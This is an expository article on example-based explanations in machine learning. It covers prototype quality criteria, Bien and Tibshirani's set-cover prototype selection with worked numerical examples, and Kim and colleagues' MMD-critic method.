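# What makes a good explanation by examples: simplicity, diversity and sparsity of prototypes

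## What an explanation by examples is, and what can be counted in it

An explanation by examples accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing stored cases that resemble the case at hand. Doctors reason this way when they compare a patient with earlier patients. Explanations in machine learning more often list input features, each with a score for how much it mattered.

In an example from *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a program classes the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. It explains this by displaying two stored reviews: "good food but worst service", with a similarity of 0.69 to the new review, and "service is really slow", with a similarity of 0.30. Each stored review also has a weight, here 2.1 and 1.1, that sets how strongly it counts towards a negative label. The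 evidence for "negative" is therefore 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1, or about 1.78. Roughly four fifths of that comes from the review about good food and bad service.

### How the comparison works

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The one above has two classes, positive and negative. Its *encoder*, a neural network, first turns each review into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. These vectors lie in the *latent space*. Training adjusts the encoder so that reviews with the same correct label tend to be close together in this space, even when they share few words. A *prototype* is a stored example, or part of one, that has its own position in the latent space and that the model can show to a reader.

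Closeness then has to become a score. Ming and colleagues measure the straight-line distance *d* between the new review and a prototype and compute the similarity as

similarity = exp(−*d*²),

which equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. A similarity of 0.69 corresponds to a distance of about 0.61, and 0.30 to about 1.10. A prototype at distance 2 would score 0.02. The score never quite reaches zero, so strictly speaking every prototype with a non-zero weight takes part in every decision, and the two-line explanation above leaves out a tail of small contributions.

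One could also measure distance between the raw inputs. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out that this mostly yields information about the data and very little about the model, which is why recent methods tend to use the latent space. But the reader cannot see that space. If a network matches two objects that are both red and round, a person may think it matched them by colour when it relied on shape.

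The simplest way to get from similarities to a label is *nearest-prototype classification*, which gives the input the label of the closest prototype. Ming and colleagues' model instead adds up the weighted similarities for each class and converts the totals into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the two stored reviews were the only evidence, "negative" would have a total of 1.78 and "positive" 0, and the model would give "negative" a probability of about 86%.

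Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights so as to lower the *training loss*, a single number that grows when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Nothing in that number rewards a good explanation. Designers who want one add a *regularisation term*, a penalty for some property other than inaccuracy:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The factor λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. Suppose one model has a prediction loss of 0.18 and a penalty of 10, and a slightly less accurate model has a prediction loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 3. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.28 and 0.23, and training favours the less accurate model. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.190 and 0.203, and training favours the more accurate one. So a wish such as "the prototypes should differ from one another" can influence a network through its loss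 only after somebody has written it as a quantity that training can reduce, and that quantity may capture the wish well or badly.

### Where the examples come from

Poché and colleagues sort prototypes by their origin. Some summarise a data set. An algorithm picks a few representative cases, such as the central member of each cluster, without needing a trained model. Others are part of a model's own computation, as in the restaurant example, where the prediction is a sum over prototypes. Researchers can also look for prototypes to explain a trained model that doesn't use them, by searching its latent space or by taking its outputs into account.

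The discussion below covers data summaries and built-in prototypes. The two overlap, since any labelled summary becomes a classifier once one adds the nearest-prototype rule. Explanations found after a model is trained raise a separate problem, which is whether the examples reflect how the model reached its output. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) says that with built-in prototypes the prediction and the explanation are the same computation. It makes one exception, which is that the computation uses a vector while the reader sees a picture standing for it, and the picture may represent the vector poorly.

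Prototypes also differ in how much of an example they keep. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, distinguish entire exemplars, such as a full patient record, from prototypical parts, such as a patch of a photograph showing a bird's beak or a range of values in a few columns of a table.

### Four criteria and three counts

Ming and colleagues named three criteria for a good set of prototypes. *Simplicity* means that each prototype is short and free of irrelevant material. *Diversity* means that the prototypes differ enough that none is redundant. Sparsity means that only a few prototypes contribute to any one decision. It is safer to call this *per-decision sparsity*, because "sparsity" has a second meaning in this literature. A fourth criterion, *coverage*, comes from work on summarising data and means that every case has a prototype close to it. *From Confusion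 to Clarity* (2025), which proposes a scoring system for prototype methods, measures something close to coverage by grouping the data into clusters and computing the share of clusters that have a representative prototype. If eight out of ten clusters have one, the score is 0.8.

Three of these criteria involve a quantity that someone might call "the size of the explanation", and the quantities are different. One is the *length* of a prototype, in words, events or image area. Another is the *global size*, the number of prototypes that the whole model uses. The last is the *local size*, the number that count towards one decision. The local size can never exceed the global size, because, as Nauta and Seifert note, the prototypes behind one decision are always a subset of the model's full set. Apart from that the three vary freely. Here are three imaginary text classifiers:

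| Model | Words per prototype | Global size | Local size | Words to read for one decision | Words to read for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30,000 | 3 | 60 | 600,000 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 150 | 20 | 3 | 450 | 3,000 |

Model A is impractical for an auditor to inspect in full, but a customer can easily read its explanation of one refusal. The reverse is true of Model B. Model C has the lowest global and local sizes in the table, but it requires the most reading per decision because its prototypes are long. For comparison, the restaurant model of Ming and colleagues had about 80 prototypes with appreciable weight, each about 15 words long, and displayed two or three of them at a time.

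A score based on only one of the counts can therefore mislead. The compactness score in *From Confusion to Clarity* depends on the total number of prototypes. It is a middling 0.5 for ten prototypes and lower for more. Model A would get a very low score, and B and C would get the same score.

The counts also depend on how they are defined. For global size, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) both count the prototypes that have a non-zero weight for at least one class. Local size is harder to define because many prototypes can each contribute a little to a decision. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* counts a prototype towards a decision if its normalised similarity to the input exceeds 0.1. The result depends on the normalisation. If the normalised similarities summed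 to 1, a model that relied equally on 20 prototypes would give each of them 0.05, and its local size would be zero.

The number of prototypes displayed is a separate count. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) observes that many image models show the ten prototypes that respond most strongly to a picture, although the decision may draw on more. It treats the display as a good stand-in for the model only if the model reaches the same decision using only those ten. This is a sensible check, and a model with short explanations can still fail it.

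The second meaning of "sparsity" is *weight sparsity*, the share of zeros among the weights that connect prototypes to classes. Suppose a model has 100 prototypes and two classes, and therefore 200 weights, and each prototype counts for only one class. Half the weights are zero, but all 100 prototypes can still contribute to every decision, 50 for each class.

### The appeal to working memory

Authors who want few and short prototypes usually appeal to working memory, the small store in which a person holds items while thinking about them. Karolczak and Stefanowski, for example, write that too many prototypes will immediately exceed a lay user's working memory and so defeat the purpose of the explanation. They cite the psychologist George Miller's figure of seven items, plus or minus two.

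Miller was much more careful with the number seven than most people who cite it. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) starts from experiments in which people had to identify stimuli that differed along one dimension. Listeners rarely confused four tones of different pitch but often made mistakes with five or more. Across pitch, loudness, saltiness and other dimensions, people could tell apart about 6.5 categories on average, with a range of 4 to 10 within one standard deviation. Miller restricted this result to one-dimensional judgments and noted that anyone can tell several hundred faces apart. People can also repeat back about seven digits immediately after hearing them. Miller did not conclude that the sevens had a common cause, and suspected a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

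Later psychologists have mostly lowered the memory figure. Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), described Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and put the real limit at three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is hard to remember as nine letters but easy as the names of three agencies. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews work showing that when people are prevented from silently rehearsing a list, they recall about three chunks, however long the list is.

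Researchers still disagree about how many units working memory can hold. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared Cowan's estimate of four units with a rival theory's seven in five experiments, using the tasks that the two camps favour. The estimates differed by about one unit when the visual-array task used a brief display, and they suggest this is because carrying out the task itself takes up one unit. They also mention researchers who reject a fixed number of slots and hold that attention spreads over all the items, with varying precision.

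How much of this carries over to prototypes? The direction does, I would say the evidence allows, but no particular number.

 

Participants in a memory experiment answer after the material has been taken away, whereas the reader of an explanation can keep looking back at the screen. It is also unclear what counts as one item, since a five-word review may be a single chunk to a restaurant owner and five to somebody learning English. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* reports that people hold only about three or four objects in visual short-term memory and remember simple objects better than intricate ones. This supports keeping prototypes short as much as keeping them few. Karolczak and Stefanowski make the same point about tables, where even one record with 500 columns is too much because the reader has to go through it value by value.

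The memory argument also applies to only two of the three counts, length and local size, because it concerns what a person looks at together. Nobody has to hold all 30,000 of Model A's prototypes in mind to follow one of its decisions. Karolczak and Stefanowski conflate local size with the total number of prototypes when they object to how many prototypes methods generate and then cite a limit on what a user can take in at once. However, they do not treat seven as an established limit for prototypes, and they ask for experiments that measure how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time.

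### Where the criteria pull apart

Shortening a prototype can change its meaning. If "good food but worst service" is cut to "good food", a negative example reads as a positive one. Using fewer prototypes can also make an explanation less clear. Nauta and Seifert imagine a classifier that detects whether a picture contains a sun or a dog. A single prototype that encodes both would score very well on compactness, but separate prototypes for the sun and the dog would be easier to understand.

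Per-decision sparsity has a similar difficulty, because showing the reader fewer examples may leave out more of the computation, and the remaining examples may no longer be enough to determine the label. Diversity can work against coverage. If thousands of reviews complain about slow service in slightly different ways, covering them closely takes several neighbouring prototypes, which a penalty on similar prototypes discourages.

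The oldest of these conflicts is between coverage and global size. A small set of prototypes leaves some cases far from all of them. Each added prototype covers more cases but enlarges the set, and it may also cover cases that belong to another class. Poché and colleagues describe ProtoSelect, a method that jointly minimises the number of prototypes, the number of uncovered cases and the number of wrongly covered ones. Any such method has to set how large a reduction in uncovered cases justifies adding one more prototype.

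## Covering a data set with few examples: prototype selection by set cover

*Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) introduces ProtoSelect, a method that adds a fixed penalty for each additional prototype. It is designed for specialists who have a large labelled data set and want to look at a short list of real cases from it, such as patients or handwritten digits. The prototypes alone should give them a good sense of the whole data set. Bien and Tibshirani also used the prototypes as a nearest-prototype classifier, mainly to show that their selections were reasonable, since accuracy is easy to measure. They did not test whether the lists helped anyone.

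### Three properties and one formula

The method needs a distance between cases and a radius, ε. The *ball* around a case contains every case that lies closer to it than ε, and a prototype *covers* the cases in its ball. A good set of prototypes for a class has three properties:

- it covers as many cases of that class as possible;
- it covers as few cases of other classes as possible;
- it contains as few prototypes as possible for the given radius.

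Where two classes lie close together, covering all of one usually means covering some of the other. Bien and Tibshirani therefore allow failures and count them:

minimise Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes).

Here ξᵢ is 1 if case *i* has no prototype of its own class within the radius, and 0 otherwise. The number of prototypes of other classes within the radius is ηᵢ, so three such prototypes add three to the total. Each selected prototype also adds λ.

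The choice itself consists of yes-or-no variables. Let α(*j*, *l*) be 1 if candidate *j* becomes a prototype for class *l*, and 0 if it doesn't. For every case *i*, whose class is *yᵢ*, two conditions link these variables to the penalties:

Σ α(*j*, *yᵢ*) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, summed over the candidates *j* whose balls contain *i*;

Σ α(*j*, *l*) ≤ ηᵢ, summed over the same candidates and all classes *l* other than *yᵢ*.

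The variables ξ and η are *slack variables*, which measure how far a solution falls short of a requirement. A problem with whole-number variables like α is an *integer program*. With only one class and no slack, this problem would reduce to *set cover*, the problem of finding the fewest sets, out of a given collection, that together contain every element. *Prize-collecting set cover* allows some elements to stay uncovered but adds a penalty for each.

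Bien and Tibshirani generally set λ to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases. Even *n* prototypes then add a total penalty of only 1, the same as a single uncovered case. The third property therefore does little more than break ties between sets that do equally well on coverage.

The problem also splits by class. The penalty for covering wrong cases depends only on where a prototype lies, and the other prototypes make no difference to it. One can therefore add it to the prototype's price:

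price of *j* for class *l* = λ + (number of cases of other classes in the ball of *j*).

Each class then has its own prize-collecting problem, which is to minimise the total penalties of its prototypes plus the number of its uncovered cases, so ten digits give ten separate problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) restates the program so that a case can be a prototype only for its own class. In the original program, any candidate can represent any class, so unlabelled cases can be prototypes too.

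### Exact and approximate solutions

With *n* candidates there are 2ⁿ possible prototype sets for each class. Seven candidates give 128 sets, and for 7,291 candidates the number of sets has 2,195 digits. Clever algorithms avoid checking them all, but set cover is *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, though, and Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for this general type of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. An exact solution for a data set of moderate size may well be feasible today. Bien and Tibshirani settled for two approximations.

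One is *randomised rounding*. It first lets each α take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the integer program into a linear program that standard software solves easily. The solution may contain 0.6 of one candidate and 0.4 of another. The algorithm then includes each candidate at random, using its fraction as the probability. It repeats the draw about 2 log *m* times for a class with *m* cases and keeps every candidate drawn at least once. If the result breaks a condition, or its objective value is more than 2 log *m* times that of the fractional solution, the algorithm starts again. The probability of this is below one half.

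The cost of the fractional solution is never higher than that of the best whole-number solution, so the final set's cost is at most 2 log *m* times the optimum for its class. For a class of 1,194 cases this is a factor of about 14, which rules out very bad selections but does not show that a selection is good. For *K* classes, the largest with *N* cases, Bien and Tibshirani give an overall factor of the order of *K* log *N*, but log *N* is enough because the total cost is the sum of the class costs. An earlier version of the work, *Classification by Set Cover* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2009), gave a weaker guarantee for a simpler rounding scheme. Its expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most *n*/*e*, which for 7,291 cases is equivalent to leaving about 2,700 more cases uncovered.

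The approximation they prefer is greedy. Starting with no prototypes, it repeatedly adds the candidate and class with the largest gain,

gain = Δξ − Δη − λ,

and stops when no gain is positive. Δξ is the number of cases of the class that the candidate would newly cover, and Δη is the number of cases of other classes in its ball. This needs no linear program, which they found slow and memory-hungry on large data sets. It also ranks the prototypes, so a reader can stop after the first ten. They offer no worst-case bound for this variant and rely on their experience that it does about as well as the standard greedy algorithm for set cover, which compares candidates by price per newly covered case.

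The greedy algorithm selects each prototype by its immediate gain, so it can select more prototypes than necessary. For example, if six cases of a single class lie at positions 1 to 6 on a line and the radius is 1.5, prototypes at 2 and 5 cover all six. But 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the same gain at the start, and if the algorithm begins with 3, it will need three prototypes.

### Seven points on a line

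A small example with two classes shows how the terms interact. Class A has points at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class B has points at 3, 4 and 5. The radius is 1.5 and λ is 1/7. These are the gains at the start, with each point as a candidate for its own class:

| Candidate | Class | Own class in ball | Other class in ball | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 2.86 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
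| 3 | B | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0 | 2.86 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 1 | −0.14 |

The greedy algorithm picks 1 for class A and 4 for class B, in either order, which leaves only the A point at 6 uncovered. A prototype there would also cover the B point at 5, so the gain would be 1 − 1 − 1/7, which is negative, and the algorithm stops. The objective is then 1 + 0 + 2/7, or about 1.29, which is the lowest possible value. Adding 6 would raise it to 1.43.

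The nearest-prototype rule now gets six of the seven points right. The point at 6 is 2 away from the B prototype and 5 away from the A prototype, so the rule wrongly labels it B. Somebody who saw only the two prototypes would think that A lies on the left and B on the right, and would not know about the exception.

Lowering λ doesn't help. Even with λ at zero, the neighbour at 5 keeps the gain from adding 6 at zero, and the gain must be positive. Reducing the radius to 0.5 does help, because each ball then contains only its own centre. Every gain is 6/7, so all seven points become prototypes. Every training point then has the right label, but the summary is the whole data set. The radius therefore determines which cases count as covered, and λ sets how many newly covered cases justify one more prototype. If λ is greater than 1, a prototype that would newly cover only one case never enters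 the set.

### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images of digits that the US Postal Service had collected from envelopes. Each image has 16 × 16 greyscale pixels. Bien and Tibshirani compared images using *tangent distance*, which largely ignores differences in the thickness and slant of the strokes. They compared their prototypes with *one-nearest-neighbour* classification, which keeps the whole training set and gives a new image the label of the closest training image.

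Over the range of radii they tried, the lowest test error was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes. One-nearest-neighbour had an error of 3.09%. The prototypes were very unevenly distributed over the digits, as the full count in Bien and Tibshirani's earlier version shows:

| Digit | Training images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 1% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
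| 3 | 658 | 551 | 84% |
| 4 | 652 | 324 | 50% |
| 5 | 556 | 486 | 87% |
| 6 | 664 | 217 | 33% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |
| 8 | 542 | 378 | 70% |
| 9 | 644 | 154 | 24% |

People write the digit 1 in much the same way. The average distance between two ones in the training set was less than half that for any other digit. The first prototype the algorithm chose was a one, and it covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and only four images of other digits, all of which looked much like ones. Because every ball has the same radius, a more varied class needs more prototypes, and users don't have to choose beforehand how many each class gets. The counts therefore reflect how varied a class is much more than how common it is, unlike those of methods that match the distribution of the data.

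Bien and Tibshirani chose the fixed radius deliberately. In a related method by Priebe and colleagues, each ball grows until it contains too many cases of another class. One large ball then covers a large region of one class, which needs few prototypes but doesn't show the variety inside the region.

The 3,372 prototypes are hardly a summary, since they make up 46% of the training set and include nine out of ten twos. The first 458 selected do summarise the data, but each of the other 2,914 is an exception that covered no new image except itself. The method still added these because λ was only 1/7,291, so covering one more image gave a gain of just under 1, which is still positive.

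Those exceptions improved accuracy. With λ at 6, Bien and Tibshirani got only the first 88 prototypes, few enough to print on one page. These misclassified 276 test images that the full set classified correctly. The full set made about 50 errors, so the short list's error rate must be between roughly 14% and 16%. The 88 images give a reader a fair idea of how people write digits, but a classifier built from them makes around six times as many mistakes as the full set.

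Only the global size, the number of prototypes in the model, varies here. Each prototype is a single image, and under the nearest-prototype rule one would show a single example for each decision, whether the model has 88 prototypes or 3,372.

### Why the lowest error flatters the method

Bien and Tibshirani say that the minimum of an error curve is a biased estimate. They tried many radii and reported the lowest error, and the radius with the lowest measured error probably did better on those test images than it would on others. Suppose ten radii all had a true error of 3%. On 2,007 images, each measured error would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. If these deviations were independent, the lowest of the ten measured errors would average about 2.4%. In practice, different radii are tested on the same images and share many prototypes, so their errors are correlated and the bias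 is smaller.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) measured the same effect for *cross-validation*, a way of tuning that holds back one part of the training data at a time for testing, in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*. In a cancer data set of 128 tissue samples with 4,718 gene measurements each, the best setting had a cross-validation error of 4.7% but an error of 8% on held-out samples. In their simulations, the bias was sizeable only when variables far outnumbered samples. The digit data have 7,291 images of 256 pixels each, so the bias there is probably modest.

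The advantage over one-nearest-neighbour is also modest, at twelve test images. Other researchers had reported an error of 2.6% for one-nearest-neighbour on the same data, which would reduce the advantage to about two images. It is safer to rely on the experiment's more general finding that, over a wide range of radii, the method used far fewer prototypes than one-nearest-neighbour and had a similar error.

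Bien and Tibshirani also ran a cleaner test on six smaller data sets, tuning the radius by cross-validation and measuring the error on separate cases. With ordinary straight-line distance, twelve prototypes gave an error of 24.2% on a diabetes data set, compared with 28.9% for all 512 training cases. On a wine data set, four prototypes gave 11.9%, compared with 3.4% for all 119 cases. On a set of spoken vowels, the tuned method kept all 352 cases. The results of a set-cover method will show when data do not compress well at the accuracy one wants, as some do not.

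### Condensation and K-medoids

Statisticians had been thinning out training sets since the 1960s, mostly to reduce the computing resources needed for nearest-neighbour classification. In 1968 Peter Hart defined the *minimal consistent subset*, the smallest part of the training set from which the nearest-neighbour rule labels every training case correctly. Methods in this tradition are called *condensation*. For the seven points above, the minimal consistent subset is 0, 5 and 6, which includes the two points on either side of the awkward boundary. Bien and Tibshirani's selection, 1 and 4, consists of the middles of the two main groups but allows one error.

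Which selection is better depends on the purpose. A newcomer needs typical cases to learn what the classes look like, whereas somebody auditing a classifier may care more about the points at 5 and 6, where similar cases get different labels. Bien and Tibshirani penalise cases near the boundary, so Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025) overgeneralise in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* when they describe a preference for such cases as the central principle of all prototype methods.

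Their own experiments also suggest that boundary cases alone can be a poor basis for classification. On a simulated data set of two interlocking crescents, they compared a selector that concentrates on the boundary with one that keeps both boundary and interior cases. Each kept about 15% of the points. The score of one-nearest-neighbour, an average of its success rates on the classes, fell by 11.5 percentage points with the boundary selector and by 2.1 with the mixed one. *Balanced Adaptive Prototype Selection for Scalable TabPFN Inference on Large-Scale Tabular Data* (2026) describes a method for choosing the examples that a pretrained model for tables receives as context. It also combines the two aims, first dividing a fixed number of prototypes among the classes and then filling each share with representative cases, cases near the boundary and cases from dense neighbourhoods.

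Eckert and colleagues report two further problems for anyone who wants to show the selected cases to people. First, tuning a selector for classification performance alone can lead it to keep almost the whole training set, much as happened with the vowels. Second, the selections are unstable. The researchers ran each method on ten versions of a data set, each missing a different tenth, and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of cases they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Averaged over fifteen data sets, the most stable method scored 0.225 and the least stable 0.057, while keeping every case would score about 0.8. They did not test Bien and Tibshirani's method, and their measure is harsh, because it counts replacing a handwritten 1 with a nearly identical 1 as a complete disagreement. Still, a reader should not attach much importance to a method's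 choice of one patient over another.

*K-medoids* is the more familiar way to find typical cases. It picks *K* real cases so that the sum of the distances from every case to its nearest pick is as small as possible. To get prototypes, one runs it on each class separately, so it ignores the other classes. In the example, with two medoids for class A, it picks 1 and 6, and would do so however many B points surrounded 6. Bien and Tibshirani found that it drew erratic boundaries where classes overlapped. On the diabetes data, its tuned version had an error of 32.0% with 194 prototypes. But it did better on the wine data, with an error of 6.8% from twelve prototypes, and on the vowel data it matched the error of the full set with only 198.

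K-medoids also requires the user to choose the number of prototypes, *K*, whereas set cover determines it from the radius and λ. *A-PETE* (2024) introduces a K-medoids method for ensembles of decision trees that sets this number automatically. *Alike Parts* (2026) extends the K-medoids formulation with a term that favours prototypes that resemble a case in the features that matter for the model's predictions.

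### What a guarantee of coverage is worth

Bien and Tibshirani justified their three properties by intuition. A later result connects two of them to classification error. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, proved that the nearest-neighbour rule on a selected set of labelled cases satisfies

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

*Coverage* is the probability that a new case falls into the ball of some selected case. *Purity* is the probability that the ball around a random case contains only cases of its own class. In the proof, the first term accounts for new cases outside all the balls, which may get any label. If a covered case gets the wrong label, its nearest selected case lies within the radius and belongs to another class, so the ball around the covered case is impure.

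A larger radius raises coverage and lowers purity. In the seven-point example, the selection 1 and 4 covers 6/7 of the points at radius 1.5, but only the balls around 0, 1 and 4 are pure. The bound is the uncovered fraction plus the fraction of impure balls, 1/7 + 4/7 = 5/7. At radius 0.5 every ball is pure but coverage drops to 2/7, so the bound is again 5/7. The actual error on the seven points is 1/7, so the bound is correct but very loose.

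Yehuda and colleagues were working on *active learning*, which involves choosing unlabelled cases for an expert to label. They had no labels yet, so they could not count wrongly covered cases and estimated purity from clusters in the data. They took the largest radius at which about 95% of the balls were pure, then greedily picked a fixed number of cases to maximise coverage. For this simpler problem, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. *DCoM* (2024) refines the error bound by giving each selected case its own radius.

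*BRIDGE* (2025) describes a way to choose training examples by balancing spread against difficulty. Choosing each new example as far as possible from those already chosen comes with a coverage guarantee. This guarantee weakens as the procedure gives more weight to difficulty, and disappears when difficulty is the only criterion. The only evidence that difficult examples are worth this loss is experimental.

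A guarantee can also hold without helping to choose between two selections. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, examined *core-set* selection, which minimises the *covering radius*, the largest distance from any case to its nearest selected case. Under a well-known bound, a small covering radius keeps the error on the full data close to the error on the selection. Equilbey showed that, when every case has one definite label, even an improved form of this bound is uninformative unless the covering radius is smaller than the shortest distance between two cases of different classes. In the seven-point example, that distance is 1, and only selecting all seven points gives a covering radius below 1.

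In experiments on one simulated and two image data sets, a smaller covering radius also did not consistently mean that the error on the selected cases was closer to the error on the full data. On the image data sets, the mean distance to the nearest selected case was a better target. Greedy K-medoids, which minimises this distance, produced purer neighbourhoods and higher accuracy than random sampling. A single outlier can determine the covering radius but barely changes the mean, so a method that minimises the mean benefits much less from using one of its few examples on an outlier.

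## Matching the distribution of the data: MMD-critic and weighted prototypes

In set cover, once one prototype covers a thousand similar cases, a second one beside it adds no coverage. An alternative is to make the list of prototypes mirror the data, so that common kinds of case appear on it more often than rare ones. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed such a method, MMD-critic, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. The user supplies a measure of similarity and the number of prototypes, and the data need no labels. Kim and colleagues also argued that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, so their method adds *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly.

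### Kernels and the three terms

A *kernel* is a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−γ*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between the cases and γ is a positive number that the user sets. With γ at 1, this is the similarity in Ming and colleagues' restaurant model. A larger γ makes similarity fall off faster with distance, so it has much the same effect as a smaller radius in set cover.

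A kernel is a similarity score that equals the inner product of two vectors, φ(*x*) and φ(*y*), which is the sum of their products entry by entry. The vectors can have infinitely many entries, but we never have to write them out. The *mean embedding* of a data set is the average of the vectors of all its cases. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two data sets is the distance between their mean embeddings, as Szabó (2017) explains in *Criticism for Interpretability*.

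Let *x* stand for the *n* cases in the data and *z* for the *m* prototypes. Multiplying out the squared distance leaves three averages of kernel values:

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) − (2/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*xᵢ*, *zⱼ*) + (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*).

The average over pairs of cases is a constant, because it doesn't involve the prototypes. The average over cases and prototypes has a minus sign, so the discrepancy shrinks when the prototypes resemble many cases. The average over pairs of prototypes has a plus sign and penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Subtracting MMD² from the constant gives a score to maximise:

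*J* = 2 × (average similarity between cases and prototypes) − (average similarity among prototypes).

In lecture slides, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the two parts "relevancy" and "redundancy". The user can't adjust the balance between them because the factor of 2 comes from squaring the distance.

### Ten points in two groups

The redundancy penalty looks like a reward for diversity, and it is one, but a fairly weak one. Take ten cases, eight in one tight group and two in another. The kernel is 1 between cases of the same group and 0 between cases of different groups. The constant is then (8² + 2²)/100 = 0.68. A prototype from the large group has an average similarity of 0.8 to the data, and one from the small group 0.2. These are the options with two prototypes:

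| Two prototypes | 2 × relevancy | Redundancy | Score *J* | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the large group | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| One from each group | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Both from the small group | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.28 |

Two prototypes from the large group score best, even though they are identical under the kernel. Choosing one from each group halves the redundancy, but the loss of relevancy outweighs this. This happens because every prototype has the same weight. Each of the two prototypes represents half the data, and the small group's true share, 20%, is closer to 0% than to 50%.

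As the list grows, the best selection changes as follows:

| Prototypes | From the large group | From the small group | Score *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.680 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.678 |

The small group first appears when the list has three prototypes. With five, the list matches the data's 4:1 ratio exactly. Set cover, with a radius that spans a group, would include the small group with two prototypes.

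The delay is longer for rarer groups. With two groups and this kernel, a group with share *s* of the data gets its first prototype only when *m* exceeds 1/(2*s*). A group that makes up 1% of the data has no prototype until the list is longer than 50. So a list can match the proportions of the data very well and still leave out a kind of case that a reader would want to know about.

Some purposes require typical cases. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a study that used MMD-critic to find prototypes of each image class, then measured whether explanations made by people were closer to these prototypes than explanations made by algorithms.

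### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Kim and colleagues build the list greedily, adding at each step the case that gives the highest *J*. A classic theorem extends greedy search's 63% guarantee for coverage to any score that is zero for the empty list, *monotone* and *submodular*. Monotone means that adding a case never lowers the score, and submodular means that a case adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one.

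In general, *J* has neither property. In the ten-point example, adding a small-group case to one large-group prototype lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.5, but adding it to two large-group prototypes raises the score from 0.6 to 0.644, so the same case contributes more to the larger set. Going from five prototypes to six also lowers the score slightly.

Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the kernel. As Jitkrittum restates the result, similarities must not be negative, and every case must have the same similarity *k*\* to itself. This self-similarity must exceed the sum of the case's similarities to all the others. Finally, no two different cases may have a similarity above

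*k*\*/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3).

For ten cases the ceiling is 1/1177 of *k*\*, whereas the example has similarities of 1. For the 7,291 postal digits from the set-cover experiments, the ceiling would be about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² of *k*\*. If no two cases are identical, a large enough γ brings a Gaussian kernel below any such ceiling, but it also makes every case look unlike every other. If *k*\* is 1, *J* is then about 2/*n* − 1/*m* for any choice of *m* cases, so the condition holds only where the choice hardly affects *J*.

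Under this condition, the score also falls at the first step of the search, from 0 for the empty list to about 2/*n* − 1 for one prototype, which is −0.8 for ten cases. The score can therefore be monotone only from the first prototype onwards, but the theorem requires it to be monotone from the empty list.

The experiments are better evidence that the greedy search works. Kim and colleagues used the prototypes to classify handwritten postal digits by the nearest-prototype rule and compared the errors with those of Bien and Tibshirani's method and K-medoids. In the results that Jitkrittum reproduces, MMD-critic did about as well or better, and its error fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added. A plain Gaussian kernel did slightly better than one that used the labels to set the similarity between images of different digits to zero.

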